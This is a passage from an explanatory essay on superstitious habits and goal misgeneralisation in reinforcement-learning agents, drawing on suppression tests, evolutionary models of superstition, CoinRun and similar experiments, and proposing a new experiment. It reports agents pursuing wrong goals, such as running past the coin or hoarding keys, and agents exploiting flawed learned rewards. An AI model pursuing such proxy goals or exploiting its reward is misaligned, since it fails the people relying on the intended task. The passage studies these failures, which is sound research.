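A habit may matter only in rare states. Suppose the shake frees cups that stick to the tray, which happens in one grasp in 500. A test of 300 grasps has a 55 per cent chance of including no stuck cup. The shake's benefit would be at most 0.2 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error even with 7,000 grasps in each group. Testers can solve this by sticking some cups to the tray on purpose, but they have to think of testing that case. Automated searches have the same weakness. When Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model, their language model was less likely to propose the right feature if nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers contained it.

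Two habits can also serve the same purpose, so that removing only one has no effect. Suppose a wobbling cup settles if the arm either shakes or pauses before gripping. Removing either habit alone leaves the success rate at 0.90, but removing both lowers it to 0.70. Testing one habit at a time would wrongly label both as superstitious. Testing every combination of ten habits would take 1,024 conditions. A more efficient design randomly decides, separately for each habit in every episode, whether to remove it, so that the same data can be used to examine all 45 pairs. According to its paper, StateMask may also overlook important states in the same episode if their good and bad effects on the final reward cancel out.

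Interventions can also put an agent in conditions it didn't train in, as when the loan model had to answer without its usual reasoning. Engineers can reduce this problem by using a default action that the policy already takes sometimes, or by adding the habit to agents that lack it. In safety-critical settings, Cheng, Wu and colleagues recommend using a simulator, because forcing random actions in the real world may be too dangerous.

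Edited episodes may be just as unfamiliar to the reward model. If it gives a steady arm a low score only because every arm in its training data shook, the audit has still found a real cause, since training responds to the score whatever the reason for it. The result is misleading only if the editing made some other change that affected the score, such as leaving a visible jump in the video where the shake was. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues used rewriting models from three different companies, which are less likely to make the same unwanted changes.

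## Whether it does harm when conditions change

The suppression test shows only whether a habit matters under the test conditions. A wrist shake that does no harm when an agent handles thousands of empty cups may spill the first full one. Biologists have argued that superstition is an acceptable side effect of learning quickly, but their argument depends on consequences and probabilities staying roughly as they were during learning.

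### When a doubtful association pays

Foster and Kokko's model, in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour* (2009), gives the condition under which natural selection favours treating one event as the cause of another. Suppose a mouse hears a rustle in the grass and can dive underground. The rustle is a cat with probability p and otherwise the wind. Escaping a cat brings a benefit b, and every dive costs c. A mouse that dives at every rustle always loses c and gains b in a share p of cases, so diving pays on average if

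pb > c

With b at 100 and c at 2, diving is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.02. If p is 0.05, the mouse gains 3 per rustle on average, even though 95 dives in 100 are unnecessary. The paper's abstract compares this condition to a mixture of Hamilton's rule, a similar inequality for when animals should help their relatives, and Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous gain justifies a bet.

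The inequality also implies that mistakes should be most common when p is low but still above the threshold. At p = 0.9 only a tenth of the dives are mistakes, and at p = 0.01 the mouse shouldn't dive at all.

An extension of the model covers events that never cause the outcome. Suppose a snapping twig means a cat one time in ten and a creaking branch never does. A mouse that could tell the sounds apart would dive only at the twig. If it can't, and both sounds are equally common, the probability of a cat after either sound is 0.05 and the mouse should dive at both. Its dives at the branch are wasted, but diving at both sounds is still better than ignoring both.

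The psychologist Bruce Hood objected in The Independent that the model doesn't address the psychology of superstitious belief and defines superstition very narrowly. This objection is weaker for a robot arm, because its habits can be explained without reference to belief.

Foster and Kokko's basic model takes p as given, while a model by Abbott and Sherratt, described in Mills's *Evolutionary reasons for believing in luck* (2011), lets the animal learn from repeated trials. The animal faces a slot machine with two levers and knows more about one than the other. Abbott and Sherratt worked out the best way to divide its trials between using what it knows and finding out more. A colleague of theirs explains in Katatrepsis' *Evolution of superstition* (2011) that they counted choosing the less profitable lever as a superstition. Superstitions were more likely when the animal lost little by them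 compared with the perceived benefit, and when its prior beliefs favoured them. The effect of having more trials depended on those beliefs.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose carrying a lucky charm lowers the payoff by 1 per trial but would add 20 if the charm worked, and 30 trials are enough to find out whether it does. Someone who gives the charm a 10 per cent chance of working expects to gain 1 per use. Testing it by leaving it at home for 30 trials gives up that gain, so the test is worthwhile only if more than about 63 trials remain. With fewer, the best plan is to keep carrying the charm without ever learning whether it works. Someone who gives it a 4 per cent chance expects to lose 0.2 per use and would normally leave it at home, but if more than about 38 trials remain, it is worth carrying for 30 of them as a test. If the results are noisy, a lucky run could then convince this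 person that a useless charm works. More trials can therefore either correct a false belief or create one, as Mills reports of the full model.

Wilkinson and Sherratt similarly conclude in *The evolutionary background to (mis)understanding an uncertain world* (2019) that superstitions readily arise as a by-product of adaptive learning. Poor reasoning need not be the cause. Mills describes a 1977 experiment in which Peter Killeen's pigeons told the results of their own actions from random events about as well as people did.

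### When costs or probabilities change

The same inequality shows how diving can become harmful when conditions change. If the mouse moves to a field with fewer cats, where p is 0.01, each dive loses 1 on average instead of gaining 3. If p stays at 0.05 but the burrow floods, raising the penalty for a dive to 10, each dive loses 5 on average. A mouse that keeps learning may eventually adjust, but one that dives at every rustle rarely sees what made the noise, so it gets little evidence of the change.

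*Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information* applies this reasoning to people. In ancestral settings, seeing a cause in a random pattern often did little harm compared with missing a real one, and rain rituals may have kept early farmers tending their crops. In other settings, the same tendency can be less useful or even harmful.

The argument justifies the mouse's dive better than the robot arm's shake. A shake that is superstitious in the strict sense never helps, so its p is zero and pb > c fails for any c above zero. The habit survives only because it did too little harm for training to remove it. The evolutionary models can justify the learning rule that produced the shake, but not keeping the shake after training. A mouse also risks its life when it tests whether a rustle is a cat, whereas engineers can suppress a shake a thousand times in a simulator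 with little risk. And developers often stop updating a policy before deploying it, and then it can't adjust at all.

### How a harmless shake can become costly

The shake may start to have side effects. Suppose the arm trained on empty cups and boxed 90 per cent of them. If it later handles full cups exactly as it did the empty ones, and the shake spills one in five, only 72 per cent will reach the box intact.

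The time the shake takes can also start to matter. Suppose a grasp takes 3.5 seconds and the shake adds half a second. The arm keeps up when a cup arrives every five seconds. If one arrives every 3.7 seconds, an arm that holds still keeps up, but the shaking arm misses about 7.5 per cent of the cups. A test at the slower speed would not reveal this problem, because the shake causes no misses until the interval falls below four seconds.

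Waiting in a corner already slowed one agent in *Superstition in the Network* during training. The walk back took about as long as the 30-tick wait, so the agent invested roughly half as often as it could have from beside the banker. If the banker returned after 10 ticks and the agent still completed its walk, the agent would invest only a sixth as often as it could, but nobody has tested this. The agents averaged 69.6 points and the best planning program averaged 190.12, but that program could use the game's rules to look ahead, so the gap doesn't measure the walk's effect on the score.

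A habit may also depend on a cue that later appears in the wrong place. An arm that shakes only near red cups might shake near a worker's red glove, much as an irrelevant blue light came to control the pecking of Morse and Skinner's pigeons. In language models, creature words spread from OpenAI's Nerdy personality to ordinary answers. A habit can also do harm when its cue disappears. If every cup in training was red, and the arm learned to grip only from the position it reaches after shaking, it may neither shake nor grip when given a blue cup.

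*Superstition in the Network* describes another game in which an agent may have relied on the wrong cue. Each mint the agent eats earns a point, but eating a tenth mint kills it and costs 20 points. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agent judged the danger from a bar showing how full it was or from the number of mints on the board. If a new level supplied mints at a different rate, only the bar would be a reliable guide. The agent played poorly even in training, so this is weak evidence about what a skilled agent would do.

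The shake could also displace a useful action. If a cup starts to tip, the arm may have half a second to catch it, and the shake lasts that long. If no cup ever tipped in training, the arm had no chance to learn whether to shake or catch first.

### Running past the coin

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The levels varied, but in training the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to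 the end.

The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned points only for the coin. Running right worked just as well in training and was apparently easier to learn. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than the researchers estimated for an agent that couldn't see it. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more variation reduced it further.

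A second agent was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. A third learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this choice was an error depends on what the designers wanted.

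To distinguish a wrong goal from a simple breakdown, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One quantity, p_agt(τ), is the probability of the path averaged over agents that pursue various goals. The other, p_dev(τ), is its probability averaged over policies with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation requires low reward in the new environment together with

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

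On a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their definition also requires that the system be able to do the intended task in the new setting. One of their experiments closely resembles the displacement of a useful action. An agent on a grid earned a reward of 1 for each apple and lost 1 when a monster hit it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent.

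The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. Shields were useless once the agent had destroyed the monsters, but it kept collecting them and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. Collecting shields had been useful in training, so it wasn't a superstition there, but the experiment shows how a habit can start to displace useful work when the environment changes.

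Shah and colleagues found a milder example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples in which it had to ask a user for the values of two unknown variables before doing a sum. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. When asked for 6 + 2, it added a useless turn to the conversation by asking "What's 6?" before giving the right answer.

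In the most harmful of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent competently followed the new partner and did far worse than a random policy. It could observe its recent rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake.

### How earlier goals persist

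In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined which goals agents learn and how long those goals last. They trained agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents had one goal, such as a red cross, while others trained on a second goal after the first. For the main analysis, they offered each of 108 agents 276 pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 mazes per pair.

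The choices were surprisingly consistent. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices, one per object, correctly predicted which object the agent would usually choose in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, although the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines had mostly followed colour. The feature an agent learns to pursue therefore seems to depend on details of the task and the network.

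Agents trained on one goal and then another still favoured features of the first goal, even when the second lacked them. If the goals shared a feature, its value grew and the second goal's other features gained less value. An early association learned by the shaking arm might likewise persist and interfere with learning the correct one. But the persistent features in these experiments had all belonged to a rewarded goal, unlike a shake that never earned anything.

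Another approach lets the agent keep learning after conditions change. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right, then continued to learn in levels where the coin was elsewhere. It received no reward information in the new levels, but the paper classes the result as correct goal generalisation.

### Irrelevant means and wrong ends

The arm's shake is an irrelevant means if the arm does it on the way to boxing a cup. Reaching the end of a CoinRun level is a wrong goal, because the agent goes past the coin to get there. Observers can't always tell the two apart by watching, but they can test for the difference by making the behaviour conflict with the task. For example, engineers could lock the wrist whenever the gripper is near a cup. If the arm then moves away to shake and never returns, shaking has replaced the task. The shake was only a means if the arm grips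 the cup without it.

Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to pursue a means to reward as if it were the goal. In one maze, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers changed the maze to have twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

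An agent could in principle come to treat a useless action as an end in itself through its value estimates. Suppose many early successes followed a shake of the arm, so the agent's estimated chance of success rises from 0.6 to 0.7 when the arm shakes. With no immediate reward and no discounting, that rise gives a prediction error of 0.1, which strengthens the shake before the arm has touched a cup. More experience should correct the estimate in familiar situations. But the estimate might still rise when the arm shakes over an empty tray, because training never included one. If the agent keeps learning there, it may learn to shake for its own sake.

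CoinRun provides some evidence for the first part of this process. The agent's critic was a network that estimated the value of each screen and guided the training of the policy. It gave much higher values to screens at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. It had apparently attached value to the end of the level, which only accompanied the reward.

When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right rather than to seek the wall that the critic had learned to value. A misplaced value estimate therefore doesn't show by itself what an agent will pursue. In the experiment with keys, the agent came to pursue a useful means as an end, but there seems to be no experiment in which an agent did this with a useless one.

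A learned reward that wrongly credits each step of shaking can more directly make shaking an end in itself, without any error in generalisation. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from goal misgeneralisation by the agent's score on its training reward, which is high if the agent exploits a misspecified reward and low if its goal has misgeneralised. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen at once. An arm might learn to shake from a faulty reward and then shake when it encounters gloves, which even that reward would not favour.

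### Changes the agent brings about itself

A distribution shift can happen because people use an agent in new conditions, such as giving the arm full cups, or because the agent's own behaviour takes it into unfamiliar situations. Shah and colleagues studied the second kind with an agent that earned reward by chopping trees and never stopped learning. Trees grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster always earned more. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and spent a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, the agent cut them all down and could never recover.

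The reward for chopping was correct, but maximising a flawed learned reward can cause the same kind of shift. Tien and colleagues' robot arm spun at speeds far outside those in the recordings used to train its reward model. A faulty reward can cause failure even if nobody changes the environment.

Chen and colleagues tested learned rewards in grid worlds, both with and without a change in conditions after training. The three tasks with rippling water used the same environment for training and testing, and learned rewards still failed in some runs. In three other tasks, a misleading pattern was present in 90 per cent of training environments but not in testing. For example, the goal beyond a row of lava was usually in one place during training but could be elsewhere in testing. On that task, standard preference learning earned an average return of 3.51, compared with 7.21 for the researchers'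 own method. When agents had to go to a particular door, which was usually in the upper wall during training, every method did badly, with returns between 1.55 and 1.68. These returns combine the effects of the faulty reward and the changed environment, so they don't measure the effect of the change alone.

If an agent moves into strange situations during training, engineers can watch and collect new human judgements of its behaviour. If conditions change only after training, engineers have to anticipate the change, for example by varying cups, belt speeds and lighting beforehand. Making the agent more capable may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and a biased reward model. Improving the environment model could make the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

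### Why a good training score is not enough

If the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs right can both earn 10 points in every level, so more levels of the same kind would not distinguish them. Suppose 2 per cent of levels have a randomly placed coin, and the agent that runs right happens to touch half of those coins. It then averages 9.9 points, compared with 10 for the agent that seeks the coin. An engineer could easily overlook that difference, even though only the levels with a randomly placed coin can show which goal the agent has learned.

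The same problem affects useless habits. If an arm boxes 90 per cent of empty cups with or without a shake, its training score can't show what a shake would do to a full cup. Testing on more empty cups would only measure the same success rate more precisely.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes two agents that both picked up a reward pill. One had trained in biased environments and relied on a more noticeable feature instead of the pill's position. Watching the agents perform the task didn't reveal this difference, but the researchers found it by changing the pill's position independently of the other features.

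A model that scores every step may still miss that an agent is pursuing the wrong objective. In CoinRun, for example, each step towards the end of a level may look competent even if the agent is ignoring the coin. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for process reward models comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can judge a step on its own. That evidence doesn't show that they can detect a wrong objective over a long task.

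### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured how much harm a superstitious habit does when conditions change. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. studied goals or strategies that had earned reward in training. *Superstition in the Network* found a walk that looked useless but didn't test it in a changed game. The case that a neutral habit later becomes harmful therefore rests on plausible mechanisms and evidence from related failures.

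A suitable experiment would begin with many arms trained to box empty cups. Engineers would use suppression tests to find arms whose shake is superstitious in the strict sense. They would randomly choose half of these arms and retrain them to grip without shaking, while the other half received the same amount of extra training but kept the shake. Retraining avoids the unfamiliar positions that locking the wrist can cause. Both groups would need to box empty cups equally well before the next stage.

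The researchers would then test both groups with full cups, a faster belt, red gloves near the tray and cups that sometimes tip. They should also test changes with no obvious connection to shaking, such as a new wall colour. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce failures, so those examples are weak evidence of how common the failures are. Drawing the changes at random from a list of everything that stayed constant in training would give a better estimate.

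The cost of the habit under a given change would be

cost = (S_still − S_shake) after the change − (S_still − S_shake) before it

where S is the share of cups that each group boxes successfully. Suppose the steady arms box 89 per cent of empty cups and 81 per cent of full ones, while the shaking arms box 90 and 72 per cent. The cost is then 9 − (−1) = 10 percentage points. With 1,000 attempts in each of the four groups, the margin of error would be about 4.6 points if the attempts were independent. Differences between individual arms would make it larger, so the experiment would need many arms as well as many attempts.

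Two additions would help identify the cause of any loss. Freezing some arms' policies during testing while others keep learning would show whether the habit fades once it does harm. Placing some cups where an arm must choose between shaking and gripping would show whether shaking is still only a means to an end.
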